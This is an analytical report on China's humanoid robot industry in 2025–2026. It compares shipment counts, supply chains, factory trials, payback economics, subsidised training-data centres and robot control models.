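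Humanoid output is growing much faster, but estimates differ by a factor of two. Three of the counts below come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). IDC's count is from TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The highest is from Tao and Zhang (2026), *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Scope |
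|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Over 19,000 | China, 77.9% of the world total |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Humanoid "Committee of 100" | Over 40,000 | China, 97% of the world total |

The two highest counts come from Chinese industry bodies, which have an interest in showing a booming sector. The sources may also define humanoids differently, for instance by including or excluding robots with a humanlike upper body on wheels.

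They also disagree about China's share. IDC's figures imply that makers outside China shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in six months. That would be a large jump from 2025, when three of the main American makers, Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics, shipped between 150 and 500 each, according to China Daily's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. A Chinese share above 90% therefore looks more likely, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) also reports a share in that range.

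Even the lowest count for the first half of 2026 exceeds the estimates for all of 2025. China Daily puts the 2025 world total at about 13,000, while the market share Unitree claims in its prospectus implies about 17,000.

These numbers are tiny next to 12.9 million electric cars, but a new industry can double its cumulative production quickly. AgiBot, a Shanghai firm that ships more humanoids than any other, had delivered about 5,100 robots by January 2026. By September it had made 20,000, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is almost two doublings in nine months. Nobody has a reliable learning rate for humanoids, but at the 9.2% Barwick and colleagues estimate for batteries, two doublings would cut the part of the cost that depends on experience by about 18%. At a 20% rate, they would cut it by 36%.

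The actual saving could be smaller, because makers keep redesigning their robots. An engineer who has learned to assemble one robot's knee joint may have to start again when the next model uses a different joint. Most of what manufacturers learned about making solar cells and batteries stayed useful for longer.

### A few large makers and many small ones

China had around 150 humanoid robot companies in November 2025, according to the National Development and Reform Commission, though some of them focus on software or parts. Production is concentrated in a few companies. AgiBot and Unitree had about three-quarters of the world market in the first half of 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.

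If robot makers learn mainly from their own production, as battery makers seem to, the two leaders will pull further ahead on cost and most of the others will never catch up. Cities that have backed the smaller firms could then have to choose between giving more support and taking a visible loss, as they did with weak carmakers. The commission has warned that a crowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. MERICS finds that many of these firms are fighting a price war and losing money before their products are fully ready to sell. In solar and cars, by contrast, the worst price wars came after Chinese firms had won most of the market.

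Unitree has done better. Founded in Hangzhou in 2016, it specialises in four-legged robots and humanoids. It had shipped more than 33,000 four-legged robots by the end of 2025, and it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids that year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose by 56% to 1.8 billion yuan, and its profit more than tripled to 387 million yuan. Unitree was selling robots years before the 2023 guidelines on humanoids, so the recent programme cannot explain all of its success, though robots had been a national priority since 2015.

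On 19 August 2026 Unitree became the first humanoid maker to list on a mainland Chinese exchange. It sold 40.45 million shares at 150.8 yuan each, which valued the company at 219 times its annual profit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). The shares closed their first day at 845 yuan, according to Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026). That price valued the company at roughly 340 billion yuan, or 200 times its 2025 revenue.

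Unitree's share sale raised 6.1 billion yuan, almost eleven times the first closing of Shanghai's embodied AI fund. The company plans to spend the money on AI models, robot hardware, new products and a factory, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026). A firm that can raise this much from shareholders needs little help from a city. But a valuation of 200 times revenue also encourages other firms and their local governments to expand, much as high prices during the shipping boom drew in new shipyards.

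### Parts from the car industry

A self-driving electric car and a humanoid robot both use sensors to observe their surroundings, a computer to decide what to do, and electric motors to move, so much of their hardware is related.

| Part | In an electric car | In a humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light | Detect traffic and obstacles | Find paths and objects |
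| Battery and its control electronics | Power the car | Power the joints and computer |
| Electric motors and drives | Turn the wheels | Move the limbs |
| Cooling systems | Protect the battery and motors | Protect the battery and joints |

Cars and humanoids rarely use identical parts. A car needs a few powerful motors, while a humanoid needs dozens of small, light ones that can stop precisely. Suppliers that move from cars to humanoids mostly bring their experience and their ability to make parts cheaply in large numbers.

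The market for electric cars also gave suppliers a reason to improve lidar, as USCC describes. Robot makers therefore benefit from subsidies that Chinese governments paid to car buyers years ago.

Several carmakers are also developing their own robots. Cheung lists XPeng, BYD, GAC, Li Auto, Changan and Geely among those with in-house teams or investments in robot firms. XPeng's humanoid, Iron, uses the driver-assistance system from its cars. GAC's GoMate uses batteries derived from electric cars, and engineers adapted its joint control from a car's drive system. NIO and Geely let robot firms test machines in their factories, and the battery maker CATL led a large investment in Galbot, a robot start-up.

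Cheung also reports that BYD makes 80% of its core robot components itself, which cuts their cost by 30–40%. Those figures come from posts on Chinese social media and news portals, so they are weak evidence.

So far the carmakers have announced more than they have sold. In June 2026 BYD's executive vice-president, Stella Li, said the company would sell robots through its car dealers worldwide, but she gave no date for mass production (Ren, 2026, *China's EV giants challenge Tesla in race to commercialise humanoid robots*). The leaders in shipments, AgiBot and Unitree, are robot specialists. The carmakers have factories, engineers and dealers that these specialists lack, but the price war in China has left many carmakers with little profit to spend on robots.

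### Parts that still come from abroad

China is home to 63% of the key companies in the global supply chain for humanoid parts, according to a Morgan Stanley count cited by MERICS. MERICS credits this supply chain for Chinese humanoids selling at less than half the price of foreign competitors. Its example is Unitree's G1, which sells for about €11,650, compared with about €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus. The comparison favors the G1, which is only about as tall as a child. The Optimus price is also only an estimate, because Tesla had not yet put the robot on the market as of June 2026.

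A count of companies also gives a maker of simple brackets the same weight as the only supplier of a part every robot needs. One such part is the precision ball screw, which turns a motor's rotation into straight-line movement. Small balls roll in the groove between the screw and its nut, so the joint moves with little friction and stops where it should. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the specialized ball screws that robots use for precise positioning.

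A Chinese industry ranking cited by MERICS gives Japan an A for motors, reducers, screws and sensors. China and Europe get a B, and the United States gets a C. Reducers are compact gears that slow a motor and increase its force. Robot makers rely on the American firm Nvidia for onboard chips and training software.

China has closed some of these gaps before. The 2016 plan named servo motors and control systems as weaknesses, and Unitree now makes its own motors, reducers, controllers and lidar. Making a part in-house means that a foreign supplier cannot easily stop production, though it doesn't prove that the part matches the best Japanese one. High-end screws may take longer because making them, like making chips and aircraft engines, benefits from long experience with very precise manufacturing, which the three leading suppliers already have.

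The price war had halved the cost of robot hands by July 2026, but the cost of high-precision parts was harder to cut, as Liao (2026) reports in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*. Suppliers face pressure to make each version cheaper because new models come out often. But some of the saving to robot makers may come from lower profits for hand makers, and that part would not last if weak suppliers closed and the others raised their prices.

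If hands make up 20% of a robot's cost and precision parts 30%, halving the cost of the hands lowers the total by 10%, and precision parts then account for a third of what remains. Each further cut to parts that have already become cheaper saves less, so a maker that wants to halve the whole robot's cost will eventually need cheaper screws or a design that uses fewer of them.

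## Who buys humanoid robots and what the machines can do

Subsidised electric cars and solar panels worked from the start, and the subsidies made up for their high prices. Humanoid robots are also expensive, but most can't yet do work that a customer would otherwise pay a person to do. The solar and car record therefore applies to humanoids only if they first become useful.

### The buyers of 2026

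Most humanoid robots go to customers who want to show or study them. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026) reports Counterpoint's breakdown of the roughly 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026.

| Use | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
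| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |
| Other | about 3% | 600 |

Fewer than 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. The breakdown does not separate sales from rentals, but rentals are probably common for performances, where an organiser may need a robot for only one evening.

Nobody has published the share of this demand that the state pays for, but it is clearly large. A Reuters review of hundreds of tender documents, carried by Allwork.Space, found that state purchases of humanoids and related technology rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024. By October 2025, UBTech had taken 630 million yuan of orders for its Walker humanoids that year, and a single data centre for robot training in Guangxi accounted for 126 million of it, or a fifth (TechNode, 2025). In January 2026 a researcher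 at the consultancy Interact Analysis said that most humanoids in use in China were in government-sponsored research centres (The Irish Times, *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, 2026).

The state also creates demand through mandates. *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) reported that a programme launched in June 2026 requires local governments and state-owned firms to test and deploy humanoids within the year. The aim is to be able to deploy them on a scale of 10,000 by December. A state firm with a quota to meet may buy robots for jobs that a person or an ordinary machine would do better, so sales in late 2026 will be weak evidence that the robots are useful.

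Reuters visited the Guangxi centre, in Liuzhou, for *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). Trainers wearing headsets guide more than 100 humanoids through tasks such as sorting crates and packaging noodles, and the centre hopes to sell the recorded movements to factories as training data. A novice trainer may need 300 attempts to record one usable movement, while an experienced trainer may need 50. Three employees said the centre had no clear path to profit.

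A robot school in Hangzhou had thirty robots in its first class. Four were placed in jobs, according to Guangming Online's *Out of the robot classroom* (2026): one guides museum visitors, one gives tours of the school itself, one plays the piano in South Korea and one inspects a Nestlé workshop. Public money pays for robots to produce data that might make later robots useful. These purchases can be sensible research spending, but they aren't evidence that anyone wants the robots for the work they do.

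### Tests in factories

In August 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a robot sports event in Beijing, beating Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Humanoids have made much less progress in factories.

The carmaker Xiaomi has released some of the most detailed results. Its robot fits nuts on both sides of a part at one station of a car plant, where the line allows 76 seconds per cycle. Shu Shu (2026), in *The People Who Make Cars, Phones and Robots*, reports that it succeeded 90.2% of the time in March, during a three-hour run without human control, and 98% by July. Human workers succeed about 99% of the time, so the robot still fails about twice as often. If each cycle is one attempt, an eight-hour shift has about 380 attempts, and the robot would fail seven or eight times and the worker about four.

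The robot also gets slower relative to a person as tasks get longer. It works at 70–80% of a person's speed on tasks of three to five seconds, 60–70% on tasks of 30 to 60 seconds, and about 30% on tasks of more than a minute. Accumulating errors are one likely reason. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time, and correcting each mistake takes time.

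Some robots beat people at short, repetitive jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2, which taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. In an electronics plant, it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. These figures come from the maker. The electronics result is good evidence of a low error rate, but an eight-hour trial is too short to show how often the robot breaks down over a year.

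Setting up robots for a job is much faster after the first time. AgiBot needed about four months to get its first workstation running in one factory and one to two weeks for each later copy, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). But Unitree, which has worked with car plants since 2024, still has to retrain its robots there for each new task, according to its founder, Wang Xingxing. He says they do only simple assembly and work more slowly than people.

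Many of these trials take place inside the company that makes the robot. Xiaomi can tolerate its own robot's failures, and no outside customer has to decide whether to pay for it. XPeng had built about 250 of its Iron humanoids by September 2026 but had no outside orders. Other robots have outside users. Galbot's S1, for example, passed acceptance tests at a CATL battery plant in March and now picks and moves materials there in place of workers, according to Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026).

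UBTech has the fullest public record of paid work. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 for about 590 million yuan. Its customers include BYD, Foxconn and Airbus, and it says some have ordered again. It also says its robots reach 60–80% of human efficiency in some jobs, up from at most half in January. But MERICS's *UBTech* (2026) describes UBTech's partnerships with large companies as pilots and concept tests. A company may pay for a pilot to find out whether a robot is useful, so a paid order doesn't prove that it is.

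### The price at which a robot pays for itself

MERICS cites a calculation by the Chinese broker Guotai Securities in which a factory worker costs about 80,000 yuan a year and a robot must pay for itself within two years. A robot that fully replaces one worker can therefore cost at most 160,000 yuan, and one that works at half speed at most 80,000 yuan. Chinese industrial humanoids sell for 300,000–500,000 yuan on average.

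A robot can work more than one shift, which raises the limit:

highest price = yearly wage × speed compared with a worker × shifts per day × 2 years

| Robot's speed compared with a worker | One shift (yuan) | Two shifts (yuan) | Three shifts (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48,000 | 96,000 | 144,000 |
| 50% | 80,000 | 160,000 | 240,000 |
| 80% | 128,000 | 256,000 | 384,000 |
| 100% | 160,000 | 320,000 | 480,000 |

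Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, told The Irish Times that 80% of human efficiency might be enough, because robots need no breaks or holidays. The table supports him for a factory that runs day and night, where the limit of 384,000 yuan falls within the current price range. But the table leaves out repairs, electricity and supervision. If those cost 40,000 yuan a year, the limit drops to 304,000. A slow robot on an assembly line also delays everyone after it, so the calculation works better for jobs that can wait, such as sorting parts.

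The robot also has to last two years. The Vietnamese site index.vn repeats a report that a humanoid's body lasts only six to eight months and that repairs can take a month. The report is second-hand and may describe older models. If it were right, a robot working one shift a day at full speed would replace no more than about 53,000 yuan of wages before it wore out.

Some humanoids already cost less than the 160,000-yuan limit. The T1 from the Chinese firm Astribot starts at 89,900 yuan, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), but a low price helps only if the robot can do enough of a worker's job. UBTech's Walker S2, which has a stronger track record in factories, sells for around 600,000 yuan. Its parts alone cost about 180,000, so it would exceed the limit even if UBTech sold it without any margin. The robot could pay for itself sooner in a rich country. At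 a wage of 250,000 yuan a year, the one-shift limit for a full-speed robot is 500,000.

Companies' payback estimates need the same check. Aitu, a sewing-technology firm, told Xinhua in July that its garment robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. A month earlier, Tide News' *Humanoid Robots Enter the Factory at Only 30% of Human Efficiency?* (2026) reported that Aitu's chief executive put that efficiency at 20–30% of a worker's. At 25% and a wage of 80,000 yuan a year, the robot would save 30,000 yuan in 18 months on one shift, or 90,000 on three. Aitu's estimate holds only if the robot is very cheap or works around the clock.

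### How far production could lower the price

A drop from 400,000 yuan, the middle of the current range, to 160,000 yuan is a 60% reduction. That would take 4.1 doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 20%, or 9.5 doublings at the 9.2% rate that Barwick and colleagues estimate for batteries.

The number of robots this requires depends on how many already exist. Chinese firms made about 12,800 in 2025, and makers shipped another 22,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026. If the average price was still near 400,000 then, about 35,000 is a more realistic starting count than 12,800.

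| | 20% learning rate | 9.2% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total robots needed, starting from 12,800 | 220,000 | 9 million |
| Total robots needed, starting from 35,000 | 600,000 | 25 million |
| Cost above 160,000 yuan per robot, starting from 35,000 | 31 billion yuan | 640 billion yuan |

The last row adds up how much each robot's price exceeds 160,000 yuan until the price falls to that level. Governments, investors or customers who want the robots for some other reason would have to cover this amount. The total is small for China at the faster rate, but about $90 billion at the slower one, close to what the Big Fund has raised for chips in three rounds.

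If the world makes 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and output doubles every year, cumulative production will pass 600,000 in 2029 and 25 million in 2034. But output can't keep doubling unless somebody buys robots that don't yet pay for themselves.

Nobody knows the learning rate for humanoids. The 20% figure is close to the rate at which battery prices have fallen for all reasons combined, while 9.2% is an estimate of the effect of a maker's own experience. Recent price cuts are a poor guide. Unitree's average humanoid price fell by 72% between 2023 and the first nine months of 2025, from 593,000 yuan to 167,000, but its production cost per robot fell by only 15%, from 73,200 yuan to 62,200. If Unitree's cumulative output doubled five times in that period, a 15% fall would mean a learning rate of about 3%. Unitree also changed its mix of models, so even that figure is a poor measure of how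 the cost of making the same robot changes.

These calculations assume that a robot works as fast as a person. At half that speed, the price would have to halve again, which would take three more doublings of cumulative production at a 20% learning rate and seven at 9.2%. Better control software could therefore raise demand as much as years of production growth.

### Too many makers, and carmakers pulling back

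In November 2025 the planning agency warned that the industry's 150 or so makers could cause overcapacity. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said that the industry had to balance "the speed of growth against the risk of bubbles", according to CleanTechnica's *Humanoid Robots Labeled Next Big Bubble For Chinese Companies* (2025). She also promised rules for entering and leaving the market, as the agency wants fewer weak makers. Little more than six months later, the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned firms launched the 10,000-robot programme, which is finding customers for such makers. Caixin's *China's Humanoid Robot Boom Sparks Fears of Bruising Price Wars* (2026) links the 10,000-robot target to founders' and investors' fears of involution.

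Prices have fallen furthest for small consumer models. Noetix sells one for 9,998 yuan, and Unitree's R1 starts at 26,900. Larger robots are getting cheaper too. Leju's Kuavo robots sold for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025, almost 26% less than in 2024.

UBTech's accounts suggest it can make robots faster than it can sell them. In the first half of 2026, its full-size humanoids had a gross margin of 66.8%, yet the company lost 339 million yuan. Its inventory grew by 71% and its cash halved. Customers owed UBTech 2.2 billion yuan, and about a third of that had been owed for more than a year. At its first-half rate, it would sell about 1,840 full-size humanoids a year. A factory that can make 10,000 a year opened in Liuzhou in September, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026).

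Carmakers were supposed to be the first big industrial customers. Machines already do most of the stamping, welding and painting in a car plant, but final assembly still needs many people. *China's Automakers Scale Back Humanoid Robot Ambitions as Reality Bites* (An, Zhai and Ding, November 2026) reported that BMW, Geely, Xiaomi, Changan and GAC had all taken trial humanoids off their production lines. The robots were too expensive, slow and inaccurate, and they wore out quickly. Xiaomi withdrew its robots even though it had reported a 98% success rate in July.

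Humanoid robots face strong competition from ordinary industrial arms. Geely's head of smart manufacturing told An and colleagues that an arm able to lift 270 kilograms costs a fraction as much as a humanoid and runs for 80,000–100,000 hours between failures, which is at least nine years of continuous use. But a change in the car's design can require an expensive rebuild of the line. A humanoid would be worth more where products change often, but only if it could learn the new task quickly.

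The carmakers are still pursuing humanoid robots but are moving them to simpler jobs, such as sorting parts and greeting customers in showrooms. XPeng has raised its robot development budget from 10 billion yuan to 50 billion. Dongfeng planned to start its own factory trial in October and wants its robot to match a person by the end of 2027. Experts cited by An and colleagues think the technology needs another three to five years.

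### The comparison with early electric cars

Optimists reply that electric cars also began with public customers. Public and commercial fleets still had about 84% of the new energy vehicles in China's pilot cities in 2012, and Shenzhen's early orders for buses and taxis helped BYD. Wang Xingxing has said robotics is where electric vehicles were a decade ago.

The comparison with electric vehicles holds for manufacturing, since a company that builds 7,000 dancing robots learns how to make joints and motors cheaply. But Shenzhen's buses carried passengers, so BYD could learn every day how they performed in the job they were built for. A robot maker learns little about fitting nuts from a robot that dances on a stage. Training centres are meant to fill that gap, and the comparison depends heavily on whether the data they collect can do so.

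Forecasts of factory demand tend to assume that problem will be solved. Wan Xin of UQI, a logistics firm part-owned by UBTech, told a Gasgoo conference that China's car industry could need at least 750,000 humanoids within three to five years. He assumed that robots would replace 15% of the industry's 5 million workers, one for one. An order of 750,000 would be more than 250 times the number of humanoids that went to all manufacturers worldwide in the first half of 2026.

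### Jobs as a political limit

Humanoids have hardly affected employment so far. If the roughly 3,900 that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 all worked at half the speed of a person, they would do the work of about 2,000 workers per shift. Many factories also struggle to hire. A government projection cited by CleanTechnica put unfilled jobs in ten manufacturing sectors at around 30 million by the end of 2025.

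Humanoid robots would threaten jobs if they succeeded. To justify today's prices, a humanoid has to work roughly three shifts a day at 80% of human speed, which would replace 2.4 workers. MERICS reports estimates that robots could eventually take over at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs, and it sees no sign that Xi plans a welfare state to support the people who lose them. State media argue that new jobs will outnumber the lost ones in the long run, but Gulf Today (2025) found it unclear how Beijing would handle layoffs in the meantime.

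Humanoids threaten the jobs of factory workers across China, including many of its migrant workers, whereas solar panels and electric cars mostly threatened jobs at foreign competitors, coal mines and petrol-car plants. Beijing can slow the change by telling state-owned firms to keep staff, as easily as it can tell them to buy robots. It would probably do so if unemployment rose sharply, and just as humanoids became worth buying, their makers would lose sales.

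## Robot control models, training data and onboard chips

Humanoids need better control software before many factories will find them worth buying. Developers train that software on recordings of movements, which were scarce until recently. Since 2025, Chinese cities have helped pay for dozens of centres where people make these recordings by steering robots through everyday tasks.

### From a camera image to a movement

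Most developers use a vision-language-action model (VLA), an AI model that takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. The phone and car maker Xiaomi describes one in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). The first part of the model is Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which already connects words such as "blue plate" with what a camera shows. Qwen3-VL turns the images and the instruction into numbers that describe the scene. A smaller network combines those numbers with the robot's current position and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

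The smaller network starts from random numbers and corrects them in five steps:

new movement = old movement + 0.2 × predicted correction

If the right movement is 10 millimetres forward and the random start is 5 millimetres backward, the correction is 15 millimetres. Five steps of 3 millimetres take the movement from −5 to −2, 1, 4, 7 and finally 10. The real network does this for many numbers at once and predicts the correction again at each step. The random start helps because there are several good ways to pick up a cup. A network that averaged them might send the hand somewhere between the handle and the rim, while one that starts from a random movement usually produces a single grip.

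A world model predicts what will happen next, such as whether a pushed cup will slide or tip over. World-action models use such predictions to choose movements. These models usually build on AI that has learned from video, and they generally need more computing power than VLAs. Tang Jian of the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics expects world-action models to suit shops and homes, where conditions vary more, according to Yicai Global's *Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI*.

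### Why robot data is scarce

Language models had an easier start than robot control models because the internet already held so much text. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable text (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Developers can train a model on any of this text by having it predict the next word. A video of someone washing dishes is less useful for training a robot because it doesn't record how far each joint moved or how hard the fingers pressed.

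Teleoperation is the established way to record robot training data. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer stores the images, joint positions and commands. The model then learns to predict the next command from the images and positions, and training adjusts its settings to reduce its errors. The recordings match the robot exactly, but every hour of recording requires a robot and an operator, who often can't feel what the robot is touching. One technology manager said that eight hours of this work often yield only one hour of usable data (Peng, 2026, *Robot Data Is Gushing Out, but Danger Signs Have Appeared*).

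Cheaper methods don't use a robot. The table's price for video comes from *Embodied AI as Data Sellers See It* (Huang, 2026), and the other prices come from *The Data Centres That Sprang Up Everywhere Are Starting to Show Their Flaws* (Yi, 2026).

| Source of data | Price per hour (yuan) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots | 500–1,000 | Slow, and needs a robot and an operator |
| People using handheld grippers with sensors | 300–400 | Developers must adapt it to a robot's body |
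| Simulation | 200–500 | Simulated physics differs from the real thing |
| Video from one head-mounted camera | 100–200 | Software must estimate the hand movements |
| Robots at work | No market price | Few robots do useful work yet |

Zhang Heng, founder of the Chinese simulation company Motphys, explains in Peng's *How Bad Robot Data Comes About* (2026) that simulators handle rigid objects well but are still inaccurate for liquids, towels and clothes. Robots at work would supply the most realistic data. Yang Lixin, a researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, says in Yu Yan's *Embodied AI Moves Towards 2.0* (2026) that the industry may lack a way for robots to learn from mistakes on the job more than it lacks data. A person would take over when a robot failed, and the correction would go back into training, but the employer saves nothing if every robot needs someone watching it full time.

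### What the city training centres produce

China had more than 70 embodied-AI training centres operating by the end of June 2026 and another 46 planned or under construction, according to Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says*. Yi counted 106 projects in August, 84 of them running, and estimated that they held more than 5,000 robots. Most commonly, a local government provides the site and money, and a company provides the robots and staff. One person who had worked on several such deals told Yi that the centres appeal to local governments because they open much faster than robot factories.

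Hefei, the city that rescued NIO, has a robot training centre with 79 robots, more than 80 data collectors and nearly 30 mock settings, including kitchens, shops and factory stations. People's Daily Online's *Embodied AI training facility drives intelligent robot development in Hefei* (2026) puts its capacity at 2 million recordings a year, or about 100 per collector per working day. If each recording lasts 30 seconds, that is about 17,000 hours a year, and the centre would need about six years to match the 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data that Xiaomi used for one model. In Shanghai, the robot maker AgiBot has about 200 robots recording data at its Lingang plant.

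Beijing's Shijingshan district opened the city's first humanoid data centre in March 2025, with about 100 robots and a target of selling more than a million recordings a year. In August 2026 Realman, the robot firm operating the centre, left and took its robots. Realman told Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) that recordings from mock rooms with fixed lighting were "too clean" to prepare robots for real workplaces. But according to Hu (2026), in *How Long Can the Data Centres' Circular Business Last?*, the company leading the project said that Realman's data had fallen short on quality and precision, and that data sales brought in too little to justify the running costs. The site reopened in September with far fewer robots, and many of its data collectors now wear motion-capture equipment.

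Subsidies for solar and battery factories worked because extra production lowered costs and buyers could use the product. Robot recordings are harder to use because robots differ in their joints and sensors, and about two-thirds of the centres in Yi's survey use a single brand of robot. A data supplier told Yi that after one company has recorded a task, another often has to record it again for its own machine. Doubling the hours recorded nationwide may therefore add little to what any one developer can use.

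The centres have done more for robot production than for data. TMTPost's *When Local Governments Become Robots' Biggest Customer* (2026) argues that the centres replaced cash subsidies with purchase orders, as governments had done earlier in solar and electric cars. The centres have 5,000 robots, a large number for an industry that had shipped about 35,000 humanoids by mid-2026, though some of the 5,000 are arms on wheels rather than humanoids. A Shijingshan company was the robot maker Leju's largest customer in 2025, accounting for 13% of Leju's revenue.

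Some of these orders are circular. According to an industry employee quoted by Hu, a local company may buy the robots on condition that the manufacturer buys back the data. Huang interviewed a data seller who had signed contracts with a robot firm for hardware and data worth several million yuan, under which neither side delivered anything. Revenue from such deals is not evidence of demand for robots or data.

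Public funding makes more sense when the recordings are free for everyone. A firm that pays for data has little reason to share it with rivals, so the market will probably supply too little shared data. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics has released a dataset, RoboMIND, which users have downloaded more than 6 million times, according to Xinhua's *A glimpse of embodied intelligence robot data and training base in Beijing* (2026).

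The central government is also trying to make training settings more realistic. A June 2026 plan requires each province to name at least 20 priority uses for robots and create places to train robots for those uses in real conditions, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026).

### Does more data reliably make robots better?

Xiaomi's researchers trained copies of one model on different amounts of handheld-gripper data and then gave every copy the same further training, mostly on robot data. They tested the copies on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes and packing a bag, in rooms and with objects new to the model.

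| Handheld-gripper data (hours) | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

The failure rate fell by about 19% with each doubling of the data beyond 2,500 hours, much as battery costs fall with each doubling of output. If that continued, cutting failures from 25% to 2% would take 12 more doublings, or about 80 million hours. At 300–400 yuan an hour, the data would cost roughly 25–33 billion yuan. Chinese embodied AI firms raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to figures Peng cites, so cost alone would not rule out collecting that much data.

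Four household jobs are weak evidence for such a long projection, and a factory doesn't need a robot that can tidy any room. Training a model for a particular job takes much less data. Xiaomi's model succeeded 75% of the time at four new jobs after an average of nine hours of additional data per job.

Other teams also find steady but shrinking gains. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained a model on video from head-mounted cameras and tested it on a simulated benchmark called RoboTwin. The results roughly fit the formula

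success rate = a + b · log₁₀(hours of video)

Success rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of data to 80.0% with 10,000, so each tenfold increase added about 4.4 percentage points. At that rate, reaching 90% would take almost 2 million hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that more data also helped in tests on real robots. Its 20,000 hours of data came from nine types of robot, which suggests that developers can pool data from different machines if they do the work of converting it.

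These studies add more data of a similar kind, but the quality of data on the market varies greatly. Peng describes an experiment in which operators taught a robot arm to pick up a block. The trained model made the right movement only about half the time when the operator could see the block but the robot's camera could not, and every time when the operator used the robot's own view. The first set of recordings was almost useless because it didn't show why the operator made each movement.

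Yao Maoqing, chairman of the data company Mifeng, confirmed to Peng that one buyer of a million hours of data found only 10–20% of it usable. Zhu Xing, who runs the robot AI unit of the Chinese technology company Ant Group, has seen models trained on three to five times as much data do worse on some tasks because the data was so unbalanced (Peng 2026, *Robots Can't Live on Coarse Grain*). More good data seems to improve performance fairly predictably, but the number of hours a centre records is a poor measure of its contribution.

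### Chinese and American models on the same tests

Xiaomi's paper compares its model with π0.5, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, and in some tests with Nvidia's GR00T N1.6.

| Success rate | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365, all tasks | 57.4% | 16.9% | 21.9% |
| RoboCasa365, new combinations of actions | 32.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| RoboDojo | 13.9% | 6.9% | – |
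| Four new jobs on real robots | 75% | 40% | – |

RoboCasa365 sets 50 test tasks in simulated kitchens. Sixteen combine actions in ways absent from the training examples, so they test whether a model can do more than repeat what it has practised. RoboDojo, also run in simulation here, tests precision, memory, long tasks, changed layouts and open-ended instructions. The real-world tasks were packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box.

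In the real-robot tests, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16 of 40. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but Xiaomi chose the jobs and ran the trials. The simulated tests have public rules, and other Chinese models also do well on them. Alibaba's Qwen-RobotManip, for example, scored 35.9% on RoboCasa365, ahead of both American models.

MERICS judged earlier in 2026 that Chinese teams still lacked general-purpose control models, but Xiaomi's results cast doubt on that. However, π0.5 dates from 2025, and the comparison leaves out Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and Figure AI's Helix, which outsiders can't freely download. Chinese models therefore lead among those anyone can test, but how they compare with the best private American models is unknown.

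Factories care most about how fast a robot works compared with a person and how long it runs without help, and these success rates measure neither. Even the best of these models scores low on RoboDojo, which shows that it is still far from handling varied work reliably.

### Computers and simulators from Nvidia

A robot needs an onboard computer because it can't wait for a distant data centre to respond when a cup starts to slip. Many Chinese makers use Nvidia's Jetson modules. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first to receive the latest version, Jetson Thor, according to MERICS. Developers also use Nvidia's Isaac software to create simulated training environments. Galbot used it to build a dataset of simulated hand grasps, and Unitree uses it to train robots in complex movements.

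American export controls have focused on chips for data centres. Jetson modules have less memory bandwidth than those chips and can't connect to other chips, so they are of little use for training large models. MERICS warns that US officials could turn their attention to the modules as they become more powerful.
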